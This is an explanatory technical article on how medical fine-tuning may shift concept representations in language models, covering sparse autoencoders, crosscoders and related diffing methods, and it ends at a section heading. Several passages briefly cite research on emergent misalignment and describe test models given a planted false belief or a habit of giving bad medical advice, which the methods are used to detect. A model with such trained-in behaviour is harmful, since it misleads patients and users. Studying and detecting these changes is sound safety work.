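# How fine-tuning changes medical concepts inside language models

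## Medical fine-tuning and the concepts inside a language model

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large and mostly general body of writing. Developers who want a model for medical work usually take an existing one and train it further on a smaller body of medical material, such as journal articles, patient dialogues or exam questions. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the original model is called the base model. Exam scores show how fine-tuning changes a model's answers, but they reveal little about how it changes the numerical patterns inside the model that represent medical concepts, such as a class of disease, an organ system or a symptom like chest pain.

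One hypothesis is that medical fine-tuning weakens a model's representations of broad categories, such as circulatory disease, and strengthens its representations of specific symptoms, such as chest pain on exertion. No study has established this as a general rule, and some results suggest the opposite.

The idea is somewhat plausible because exam questions and patient dialogues are full of particular findings, and the expected answer is usually a named disease or a treatment, seldom an organ system. A model could get better at such material by linking findings more closely to diagnoses and relying less on the organ system in between. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine by Supervised Fine-Tuning*, similarly suggested that training a model to imitate sample answers mostly strengthens word association. They measured only the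 models' outputs, so this suggestion remains untested. But knowing that a question concerns the heart narrows the plausible answers, so training that rewards correct answers could just as well preserve or sharpen the organ-system category.

The pattern would matter for triage, where the person sorting patients often only needs to judge that a problem may be cardiac and cannot wait, without diagnosing it. A model with a weakened cardiac category might handle a textbook heart attack well but miss a patient who has nausea and fatigue without chest pain. When Savage and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,300 patient messages, the models' scores for judging urgency fell from 0.81 to 0.79 and from 0.88 to 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. Neither drop met the study's threshold for statistical significance, and these scores do not measure whether a category weakened.

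Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *HuatuoGPT-3* that models trained by imitation reproduce what their examples contain and may struggle with underrepresented cases. A rare metabolic disorder, for example, might appear in the training data only a few times or never, so a model has to rely largely on general knowledge of metabolic disease. If fine-tuning weakened that knowledge, the model's performance would presumably fall more on rare conditions than on common ones.

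### How developers make medical models

In continued pretraining, a model keeps training to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but on medical text. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models on a German medical corpus of 9.5 billion tokens and tested them at 18 points during training. The quality of free-text answers, as rated by another model, reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, whereas accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion. With only six models suitable for the direct comparison, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). It is still a reason to be cautious about any single before-and-after comparison, because a model may learn the style of medical writing well before its medical knowledge stabilizes.

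Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of questions and model answers. For a question *q* and a reference answer made of tokens *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log π(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer after seeing everything before it. Nothing in this formula refers to a concept. A category or a symptom changes inside the model only so far as the change makes the reference answers more probable.

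Medical fine-tuning can involve several steps, as it did for Aloe Beta, a family of open medical models. In *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025) began with supervised fine-tuning on about two million samples, a fifth of them non-medical to preserve the models' general skills. They then merged the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with those of general-purpose assistants from the makers of the base models. Finally, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

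Reinforcement learning does not need a reference text. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) rewrote exam questions as open problems with a single correct answer. They first trained the model on 20,000 worked solutions with supervised learning. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o then checked each new answer against the correct one. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0.1, and a response that did not reason before answering 0. A penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model kept the training stable.

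Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may affect concepts differently. In a small experiment for HuatuoGPT-3, Chen and colleagues invented a drug called AHA-Medicine and tried to teach it to a model. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model never produced the name and so was never rewarded for it. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning taught it the name. Supervised fine-tuning can add something new to a model through imitation, while reinforcement learning mostly works on what the model can already produce. The proposed shift from categories to symptoms might therefore hold for one method and not the other.

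MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, also uses distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to possible next tokens. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the teacher's material included several medical question sets and about 200,000 synthetic questions. The 4-billion-parameter version also went through continued pretraining on medical images paired with text, but no text-only medical data was added at that stage. The successor described in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) also starts from Gemma 3 and combines the same kinds of training.

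Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, concerns which numbers may change, so developers can combine it with any of these training objectives. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every entry of a weight matrix *W*₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze *W*₀ and trained only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*.

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a medical example, in which rank-16 adapters with about 10.1 million trainable parameters were added to the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3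 and trained on about 168,000 medical questions. A small correction to the weights can still have a large effect on concepts, because every later layer works on the altered output.

| Medical model | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Continued pretraining with images, distillation, reinforcement learning |
| MedGemma 27B (text-only) | Gemma 3 27B | Distillation, reinforcement learning |
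| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, 70B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 70B Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| Aloe Beta 8B, 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | Supervised fine-tuning, merging, preference optimisation |
| Aloe Beta 7B, 72B | Qwen 2.5 7B, 72B | Supervised fine-tuning, merging, preference optimisation |
| II-Medical-8B | Qwen3-8B | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |

The middle column matters because it affects what a comparison with the base model can show. HuatuoGPT-o1 started from models that could already follow instructions and hold a conversation. Aloe Beta started from models without that training and acquired it along with the medicine, so a difference between Aloe Beta and its base model could come from either kind of training. The first Aloe release, which *Aloe* (2024) describes, merged its fine-tuned Llama 3 model with two general chat models, which makes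 the comparison even harder to interpret. Intelligent Internet's *II-Medical-8B* was trained more simply, with eight passes over a collection of reasoning examples and then reinforcement learning on hard problems, though its data also included 15,000 mathematical samples.

### Hidden states, directions and superposition

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer updates the numbers, partly using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. The list at a given layer is called the token's hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. In the early layers, the hidden state for "pain" reflects little more than the word itself. In later layers, it can also reflect that the pain is in the chest, that it comes on when climbing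 stairs, and that the patient is 60.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. The simplest way to find such a concept direction is to collect hidden states from texts where the concept is present and from texts where it is absent, average each group, and subtract:

**v** = mean(**h** with concept) − mean(**h** without concept).

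The reading for a new hidden state **h** is its projection onto the direction **v**, **h** · **v** / ‖**v**‖. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) computed such directions for disease categories from hospital discharge notes, averaging over all the tokens in each note.

A single neuron rarely corresponds to a single concept. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) count a neuron as active when its activation value is above zero, in which case it adds its own contribution to the hidden state. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain that the information for "heart failure" or "anxiety" is spread over many neurons, each of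 which also takes part in many other concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies it to medical search. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. The American version of the ninth International Classification of Diseases alone has roughly 14,000 diagnosis codes, and medicine is a small part of what a general model represents. Far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles. Concepts then interfere with one another, but the interference stays tolerable because few concepts occur in any one passage.

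Overlap between concept directions makes it hard to say that one concept has weakened while another has strengthened. Suppose the directions for chest pain and circulatory disease have a cosine of 0.2, a modest overlap. Adding five units along the chest-pain direction then raises the circulatory reading by one unit, though nothing specific to circulatory disease has changed. With a cosine of −0.2, the same addition lowers the reading by one unit. Researchers often try to separate overlapping concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A symptom feature responds to a specific complaint or finding.

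### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's hidden states, such as whether a note concerns respiratory disease. Its accuracy on new notes measures decodability, or how well the probe can detect the concept. High decodability does not show that the model uses the concept, because hidden states can contain information that does not affect the answer.

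Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Researchers run a model on one input, replace a hidden state at a chosen layer with the corresponding one from another run or another model, and check whether the output changes. If inserting a hidden state from a fine-tuned model changes the base model's answer from "pneumonia" to "pulmonary embolism", that state contained enough information to cause the change.

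Steering changes the hidden state while the model runs by adding or subtracting a multiple of a concept direction. If adding the circulatory direction makes circulatory diagnoses more likely, and adding unrelated directions of comparable size does not, the circulatory direction has a causal effect on the answer. Researchers need to choose the multiple carefully, because a large enough one will disrupt almost any answer.

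### From organ systems to symptoms

All of these methods need labelled examples, and medicine has an unusual supply. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) groups individual diagnosis codes into broad chapters, and after nearly every hospital stay a trained coder reads the record and assigns codes to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used these codes as expert labels. They kept only the main code for each note, because the others often include entries carried over from earlier visits or added for billing. They then grouped the notes into the 17 disease chapters of the ninth edition, because they doubted that a model's internal representations could separate individual codes.

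The circulatory chapter of that edition covers codes 390 to 459, and each level within it is a more specific kind of the one above. Codes 410 to 414 are ischemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood, and 410 is acute myocardial infarction, or heart attack. Code 410.1 narrows this to one region of the heart's front wall, and a fifth digit records whether the patient is in the first episode of care.

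Chest pain doesn't fit naturally on this branch. The classification lists it under 786.5, in a separate chapter for symptoms and ill-defined conditions, while angina, which is chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle, is at 413 among the circulatory diseases. Chest pain can also come from pneumonia, acid reflux, inflamed rib cartilage or a panic attack, and those belong to the respiratory, digestive, musculoskeletal and mental chapters.

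SNOMED CT, a much larger terminology for electronic health records, allows a concept to have several parents. Viral pneumonia is both an infection and a lung disease, and chest pain is both a kind of pain and a finding in the chest. But SNOMED CT does not put chest pain under myocardial infarction, because chest pain is a symptom of a heart attack, not a kind of heart attack.

The hypothesis about fine-tuning mixes two contrasts, broad against specific and disease against symptom. Comparing ICD chapters with single codes addresses mainly the first. The second is harder to study with coded records because official American guidelines tell coders to leave out symptoms that are an integral part of a diagnosed disease. For example, the record of a patient who arrived with chest pain and turned out to have a heart attack normally has a code for the heart attack but none for the pain. Symptom labels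 therefore have to come from somewhere else, often from people who look at what activates a feature and name it. Metzger and colleagues point out that physicians may disagree on the name. One might label a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a blood marker of heart damage) as myocardial infarction, while another might label it as unstable angina.

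## How to measure whether a concept has weakened or strengthened

If a researcher reports that a model's concept of respiratory disease weakened during medical fine-tuning, the report could mean any of four things:

- The concept has a lower average activation over a fixed set of prompts.
- The concept fires, meaning that it shows up at all, on fewer of those prompts.
- A probe has more trouble telling respiratory prompts from others, so decodability has fallen.
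- Removing the concept from the hidden states changes the model's answers less than it did before.

These can change independently, sometimes in opposite directions. The hypothesis that categories weaken while symptoms strengthen could refer to any of them, so anyone testing it has to choose which to measure.

### Sparse autoencoders and the change score

Most attempts to follow individual concepts through fine-tuning use a sparse autoencoder. For a hidden state **h**, the standard version, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes out in full, computes

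**f** = ReLU(*E* **h** + **b**)

**ĥ** = *D* **f** + **c**.

The encoder matrix *E* has one row for each feature, and **b** and **c** are constant vectors learned in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activation *f*ᵢ of feature *i* is either zero, when the feature is silent, or a positive strength. The decoder matrix *D* then rebuilds the hidden state. Its *i*-th column, **d**ᵢ, is the direction that feature *i* contributes. Training minimises

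L = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt hidden state. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so keeps most features at zero. Many newer autoencoders instead keep only the *k* largest activations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features and kept 100 of them for each token.

An activation has no natural unit. Doubling *f*ᵢ and halving **d**ᵢ gives exactly the same rebuilt hidden state, so an activation of 2.0 for one feature isn't necessarily "more" than 1.0 for another. A fair comparison takes the same feature in the same dictionary, before and after fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did this for GPT-4o, running one autoencoder on the model before and after fine-tuning on correct or incorrect advice and ranking the features by

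change score of feature *i* = mean *f*ᵢ after fine-tuning − mean *f*ᵢ before,

with both means taken over the same prompts.

Here is an invented example with 100 prompts and two features:

| Feature (invented numbers) | Prompts on which it fires | Strength when it fires | Mean over 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease, before | 60 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Respiratory disease, after | 60 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
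| Breathlessness, before | 10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Breathlessness, after | 25 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

The respiratory feature fires on the same 60 prompts as before but less strongly, which gives it a change score of −0.30. The breathlessness feature scores +0.30 because it fires on more prompts, although no more strongly than before. The two scores resemble the proposed pattern, but they reflect different kinds of change.

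The respiratory feature also still detects respiratory disease as well as it did before fine-tuning. A common measure of detection is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen respiratory prompt gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen other prompt, with ties counting as half. Suppose 50 of the 100 prompts concern respiratory disease, and the feature fires with equal strength on 45 of these and 15 of the rest. Its AUC is then 0.80. Fine-tuning only made the activations smaller. It multiplied each one by 0.75, which keeps the prompts in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.80.

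A rising score is just as ambiguous. Suppose 20 of the prompts mention breathlessness, and the feature at first fires on 10 of those and on nothing else, for an AUC of 0.75. If the 15 additional prompts include the 10 mentions it had missed, the AUC rises to 0.97. If none of the 15 mention breathlessness, the AUC falls to 0.66. The change score is +0.30 in both cases, even though the feature detects breathlessness less well in the second.

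Measuring the causal effect requires a separate experiment. A researcher can subtract *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ from the hidden state in each model and record how far the probability of a respiratory diagnosis falls. If the fine-tuned model's later layers respond a third more strongly to this direction, an activation of 1.5 affects the answer as much as an activation of 2.0 did before fine-tuning, so the concept's influence has not weakened.

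The order of averaging and encoding also matters, especially for rare symptoms. At each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) averaged the hidden states over 115 neutral prompts and then encoded that average with a frozen autoencoder from the base model. This is a reasonable way to follow overall drift, but it can erase a feature that is rarely active. For example, a symptom feature might have a value of 2 on ten out of 100 prompts and −1 on the other 90, before the ReLU. Encoding each prompt first gives a mean activation of 0.20, while averaging first gives −0.7, which the ReLU turns into zero. A feature for a broad category that applies to most of the prompts would stay above zero, so averaging first could by itself make a study miss symptoms but detect categories.

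Fine-tuning can also change the size of all hidden states. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found larger hidden states in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base model. Such growth tends to raise many activations together, including those of features unrelated to medicine. Higher activations of symptom features are therefore better evidence that a medical concept has strengthened if the activations of features for cooking or football did not also rise.

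Averages over groups of features need similar care, because an average over 50 category features could easily depend on one or two of them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning in three domains and found that only 7% to 27% of features had changed at all, and that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total change.

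### Does the base model's dictionary still fit?

A change score requires one dictionary that describes both the base model and the fine-tuned model. The easiest approach is to train a dictionary on the base model, or download an existing one, and apply it to both. This works only if the fine-tuned model's hidden states are still close enough to those the dictionary was trained on.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested this on Gemma-2b, with a version fine-tuned on Python code, and on Mistral-7B, with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. It used one existing dictionary for each pair. The results were very different:

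| Measure | Gemma-2b | Gemma-2b, Python | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.97 | −10.27 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Added prediction loss when the rebuilt hidden state replaces the real one | 0.51 | 4.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Features that never fire | 48.1% | 0.1% | 0.76% | 0.64% |

A negative share of variance explained means that the dictionary did worse than guessing the average hidden state every time, so it no longer usefully described the Python model's hidden states. The results for individual features were similar. In samples of ordinary features, activations before and after fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, although about a tenth of the Gemma features still correlated above 0.8.

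This failure could mislead someone looking for strengthened concepts, as the row for silent features shows. Nearly half of the features in Gemma's dictionary were silent in the base model, and almost all of those fired in the Python model. A naive change score would count thousands of features as strengthened, but a shift in the hidden states is the more likely explanation. In a sample of 100 of these newly active features, activations were mostly tiny and never exceeded 1.1.

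Gemma-2b may be an unusual case. Its Python version came from the instruction-tuned model, so an additional round of fine-tuning separated it from the base model. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* had found that dictionaries carried over well from base to chat for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen 1.5 model, but not for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights were unusually different. In the Python and mathematics comparison, the average cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states for the same token also predicted the outcome, and it takes little compute to measure. It was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair.

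Later studies of other models found better transfer. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), dictionaries trained on the base Gemma 2 9B model raised the instruction-tuned model's prediction loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the instruction-tuned model itself. Galichin and colleagues tested six Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models at three depths each. Switching from general text to chat text raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 or 3. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reported good transfer in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, at every tested layer except the deepest, so a dictionary that works in the middle of a model may not work near its output.

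None of these tests used a medical model, and the comparison of Gemma and Mistral ran its dictionaries on their training text, not on code or mathematics. A medical study would need to measure reconstruction error on clinical text, in both models and at the layer being studied, before interpreting any change score.

Even a good fit leaves two problems. Anything new in the fine-tuned model has no entry in the base dictionary, so it ends up in the reconstruction error or spreads over unrelated features. A concept's direction may also have rotated, which can look like weakening. In the example above, the respiratory feature's activation fell from 2.0 to 1.5. A rotation of about 41 degrees, with no loss of length, would reduce a simple projection by the same amount, since the cosine of 41 degrees is about 0.75. The concept would be just as strong, but the dictionary would still measure it along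 the old direction. Probes have the same weakness if researchers train them on the base model and reuse them on the fine-tuned one. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model shows whether the information is still there.

Galichin and colleagues found evidence that a base model's dictionary can fit a chat model well even when its features behave very differently in the two models. They examined the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens for which the two models' hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On the same token, the features active in the two models overlapped by only 10% to 50%, measured as the number active in both divided by the number active in either. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. In medicine, this would mean that a model can keep all its features for categories and symptoms but apply them to different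 patients.

### Training one dictionary on both models

A researcher can also train a single autoencoder on pooled hidden states from the base and fine-tuned models. Running each model's hidden states through it separately gives every feature one activation before fine-tuning and one after, so the change score described above still applies. Unlike an autoencoder trained only on the base model, this one can learn features for concepts found only in the fine-tuned model.

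A pooled dictionary still has only one direction per feature. If the direction for asthma rotates during fine-tuning, the dictionary may learn a compromise between the old and new directions, or it may learn two entries for asthma, one for each model. The second outcome would look like one concept vanishing and another appearing. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) similarly argues that shared dictionaries average away features that rotate or become more specialised. It instead trains a separate dictionary for each stage of the model's training and then aligns their features. It initialises the second dictionary from the first, so most features keep their identity.

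Another approach is to train the autoencoder on the difference between the two models' hidden states. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda compared this approach with the crosscoders described below. They fed base-model hidden states into the later layers of the chat model, added the change that each method had reconstructed, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. The autoencoder trained on differences closed 88% of the gap, against 60% for a crosscoder. However, a feature of the difference has no "before" value, which makes it less useful for measuring weakening. A researcher who finds a feature pointing away from the cardiac direction still has to examine the two models to learn whether the cardiac category faded, rotated or fired less often.

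### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary with a separate direction for each model. A crosscoder takes the base model's hidden state **h** and the fine-tuned model's hidden state **h′** for the same token and encodes them together. The result is one activation *f*ⱼ per feature, from which it rebuilds both (leaving out the constants):

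**ĥ** = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ **d**ⱼ

**ĥ′** = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ **d′**ⱼ.

The comparison then rests on the lengths of the two directions. One common score is

*r*ⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖**d′**ⱼ‖ − ‖**d**ⱼ‖) / max(‖**d**ⱼ‖, ‖**d′**ⱼ‖)].

The score is 0 if only the base model uses the feature, 0.5 if the feature has equal lengths in both models, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it. Minder and colleagues counted features between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared and those above 0.9 as specific to the fine-tuned model. The invented respiratory feature, 25% weaker after fine-tuning, would score 0.375.

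The angle between **d**ⱼ and **d′**ⱼ measures how far training rotated a feature's direction, which a pooled dictionary can't show. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used this angle and the vectors' lengths to sort shared features into those that training had preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected. The hypothesis predicts something close to attenuation for broad categories. Rotation seems common enough to be worth checking, since in one of Minder and colleagues' crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, only 61% of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions.

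The invented breathlessness feature is harder for a crosscoder to represent. After fine-tuning, its strength stayed the same but it fired on 25 prompts instead of 10. Each crosscoder feature has a single activation for both models, so it cannot represent a concept that fires on a prompt in one model but not the other. The neatest solution is to use one shared feature for the original 10 prompts and another, specific to the fine-tuned model, for the additional 15. Breathlessness would then appear on the list of "new" features, even though the base model already had the concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoders can't distinguish new concepts from old ones that fire in new contexts.

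### Shared concepts that look new

The original crosscoder uses the L1 penalty, which for two models becomes

λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ (‖**d**ⱼ‖ + ‖**d′**ⱼ‖).

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the fine-tuned model.

One error that crosscoders can make is called complete shrinkage. Penalizing length makes every contribution a little smaller than it should be, and can reduce small contributions to zero. In a simplified case with one feature, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each model's contribution. If the true contributions are 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the fine-tuned model, and the penalty subtracts 0.3, the crosscoder reports 0 and 0.7. The concept became about three times as strong, but it looks as though fine-tuning created it.

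In the other, latent decoupling, the crosscoder replaces one shared feature with two, one for each model. Suppose the shared feature has activation α, direction **d** in the base model and direction **d′** in the fine-tuned model. Its sparsity penalty is α(‖**d**‖ + ‖**d′**‖). A base-only feature with direction **d** and a fine-tuned-only feature with direction **d′**, each with activation α, have the same total penalty and reconstruct both hidden states equally well, so the loss is no lower for the correct description, the single shared feature. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only feature whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. Some pairs fired on much the same text, but about 60% fired mostly on different text, which suggests that the two models often encode a concept in a similar way but use it in different contexts.

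Minder and colleagues' test for these errors is Latent Scaling. For a feature that looks new, it finds the multiple β that best explains the base model's hidden states,

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β *f*ⱼ **d′**ⱼ − **h**‖²,

summed over many tokens. It then finds β′ in the same way for the fine-tuned model's hidden states and computes the ratio ν = β/β′. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. To tell the two errors apart, the authors repeat the calculation on separate parts of the hidden state. After complete shrinkage, the base model's share of the concept turns up in the reconstruction error. After latent decoupling, it turns up in the reconstruction, where other features have supplied it.

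In a simple on-or-off case, β is the concept's strength multiplied by how often the concept is present when the feature fires. For example, a breathlessness feature might fire on 25 prompts in the fine-tuned model, while the base model had the concept at the same strength on only 10 of them. The ratio would be 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if the base model had the concept on all 25 prompts at 40% of the strength. Latent Scaling is a good check on claims that a concept is new, but it doesn't separate strength from frequency.

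The remedy that Minder and colleagues recommend, BatchTopK, replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed budget. Across a batch of *n* inputs, training keeps the *nk* largest values of *f*ⱼ(‖**d**ⱼ‖ + ‖**d′**ⱼ‖) and sets the rest to zero. No penalty pulls the lengths towards zero any more, and splitting a shared concept in two now uses up two places in the budget instead of one. The authors trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models and counted an apparently new feature as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

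| Comparison | L1: apparently new features | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and its chat version | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |
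| Gemma 2 2B chat and the medical model Meditron3-Gemma2-2B | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |

The direction lengths also better indicated which features affected the chat model's output when the crosscoder used BatchTopK. For the Gemma 2 2B chat pair, Minder and colleagues ranked the 3,176 features with the highest scores, added each half of the ranking to the base model's hidden states, and ran the results through the chat model's later layers. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own output, compared with 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

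In the Meditron3 comparison, a study that used only the older method would have reported that medical fine-tuning created 246 concepts, and 235 of them would have been false. BatchTopK gave a count of zero, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning added nothing, because BatchTopK favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Applying Latent Scaling to the BatchTopK crosscoder did identify 13 features with ratios below 0.2. The comparison covered only one middle layer and concentrated on features that appeared, so it leaves open whether any broad category weakened.

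Counting features that disappear is also difficult. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared models from Anthropic and kept finding nearly equal numbers of features specific to each model. Many of these fired on unrelated texts, and they were active about ten times as often as shared features. A simulation with known concepts provided a likely reason. When a dictionary has too few entries, a feature that helps to rebuild only one model is useful enough to include only if it is active very often, so it tends to combine several concepts. The researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared by design, with a much lower penalty, and the remaining features became easier to interpret. The equal numbers persisted, and the simulation reproduced them only when some concepts fired in different contexts in the two models. Equally long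 lists of lost categories and gained symptoms could therefore come from changes in when concepts fire.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Training on a few thousand medical dialogues may change a model's hidden states only slightly. An ordinary crosscoder is poorly suited to that, because rebuilding the large part that stayed the same does far more to reduce its error than rebuilding the small part that changed. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a second loss for the difference between the models,

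L_Δ = ‖(**h′** − **h**) − Σⱼ *f*ⱼ (**d′**ⱼ − **d**ⱼ)‖².

The sum leaves out the 20% of the dictionary reserved for shared features, so only the remaining 80% can explain the difference. The remaining features also have a smaller activation budget, which forces the explanation to be compact. The base model answered 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answered another 100,000, so that the difference would be easier to detect. Both models then processed all of the resulting text.

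They tried the method on ten models with known, narrow changes, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving bad medical advice. For all ten, it found at least one feature that changed the model's behaviour in the expected way when they steered with it. A crosscoder with reserved shared features but no difference loss did so for six models, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders did so for at most five. As a control, they also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. The relative lengths of the directions stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference.

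For medical categories, the main limitation is that the study examined only the three features with the highest relative length from each model, to find the cause of a known behaviour. A category that had lost a quarter of its strength would probably not be among them. The method could still help find such changes if researchers defined the category and symptom features in advance and examined both ends of the ranking.

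### Linear CKA

Every method so far requires choosing a layer, and a dictionary for each layer of a large model is expensive. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a cheap way to see where two models differ most. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for comparing neural networks. Let *X* and *Y* contain the base and fine-tuned models' hidden states at one layer, with one row per token and the average of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

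CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ *X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ *X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ *Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of hidden states are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

CKA doesn't indicate which concepts changed. If hidden states vary equally along 100 unrelated directions, one of which represents circulatory disease, erasing that direction lowers CKA only to 0.995. Erasing the direction for chest pain instead would lower it by the same amount. If fine-tuning multiplied every hidden state by 0.75, CKA would stay at 1, even though every concept would have a lower activation. Directions with a lot of variation also dominate the score, so a change in answer style could easily hide a change in a rare disease.

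CKA is useful for choosing which layers to examine. Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations, but they also cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly altered the upper layers. If CKA between a medical model and its base model stays near 1 until the last quarter of the layers and then drops, a crosscoder trained on a middle layer could miss most of what changed.

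## How a feature dictionary can mimic a shift from categories to symptoms

Sparse autoencoders can describe the same model at different levels of detail. One dictionary might have a single feature for respiratory disease, while a larger one has separate features for asthma, pneumonia and breathlessness. A researcher who used the first dictionary on a base model and the second on a fine-tuned model would see the category replaced by several more specific features, even if the two models were identical.

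### Splitting and absorption

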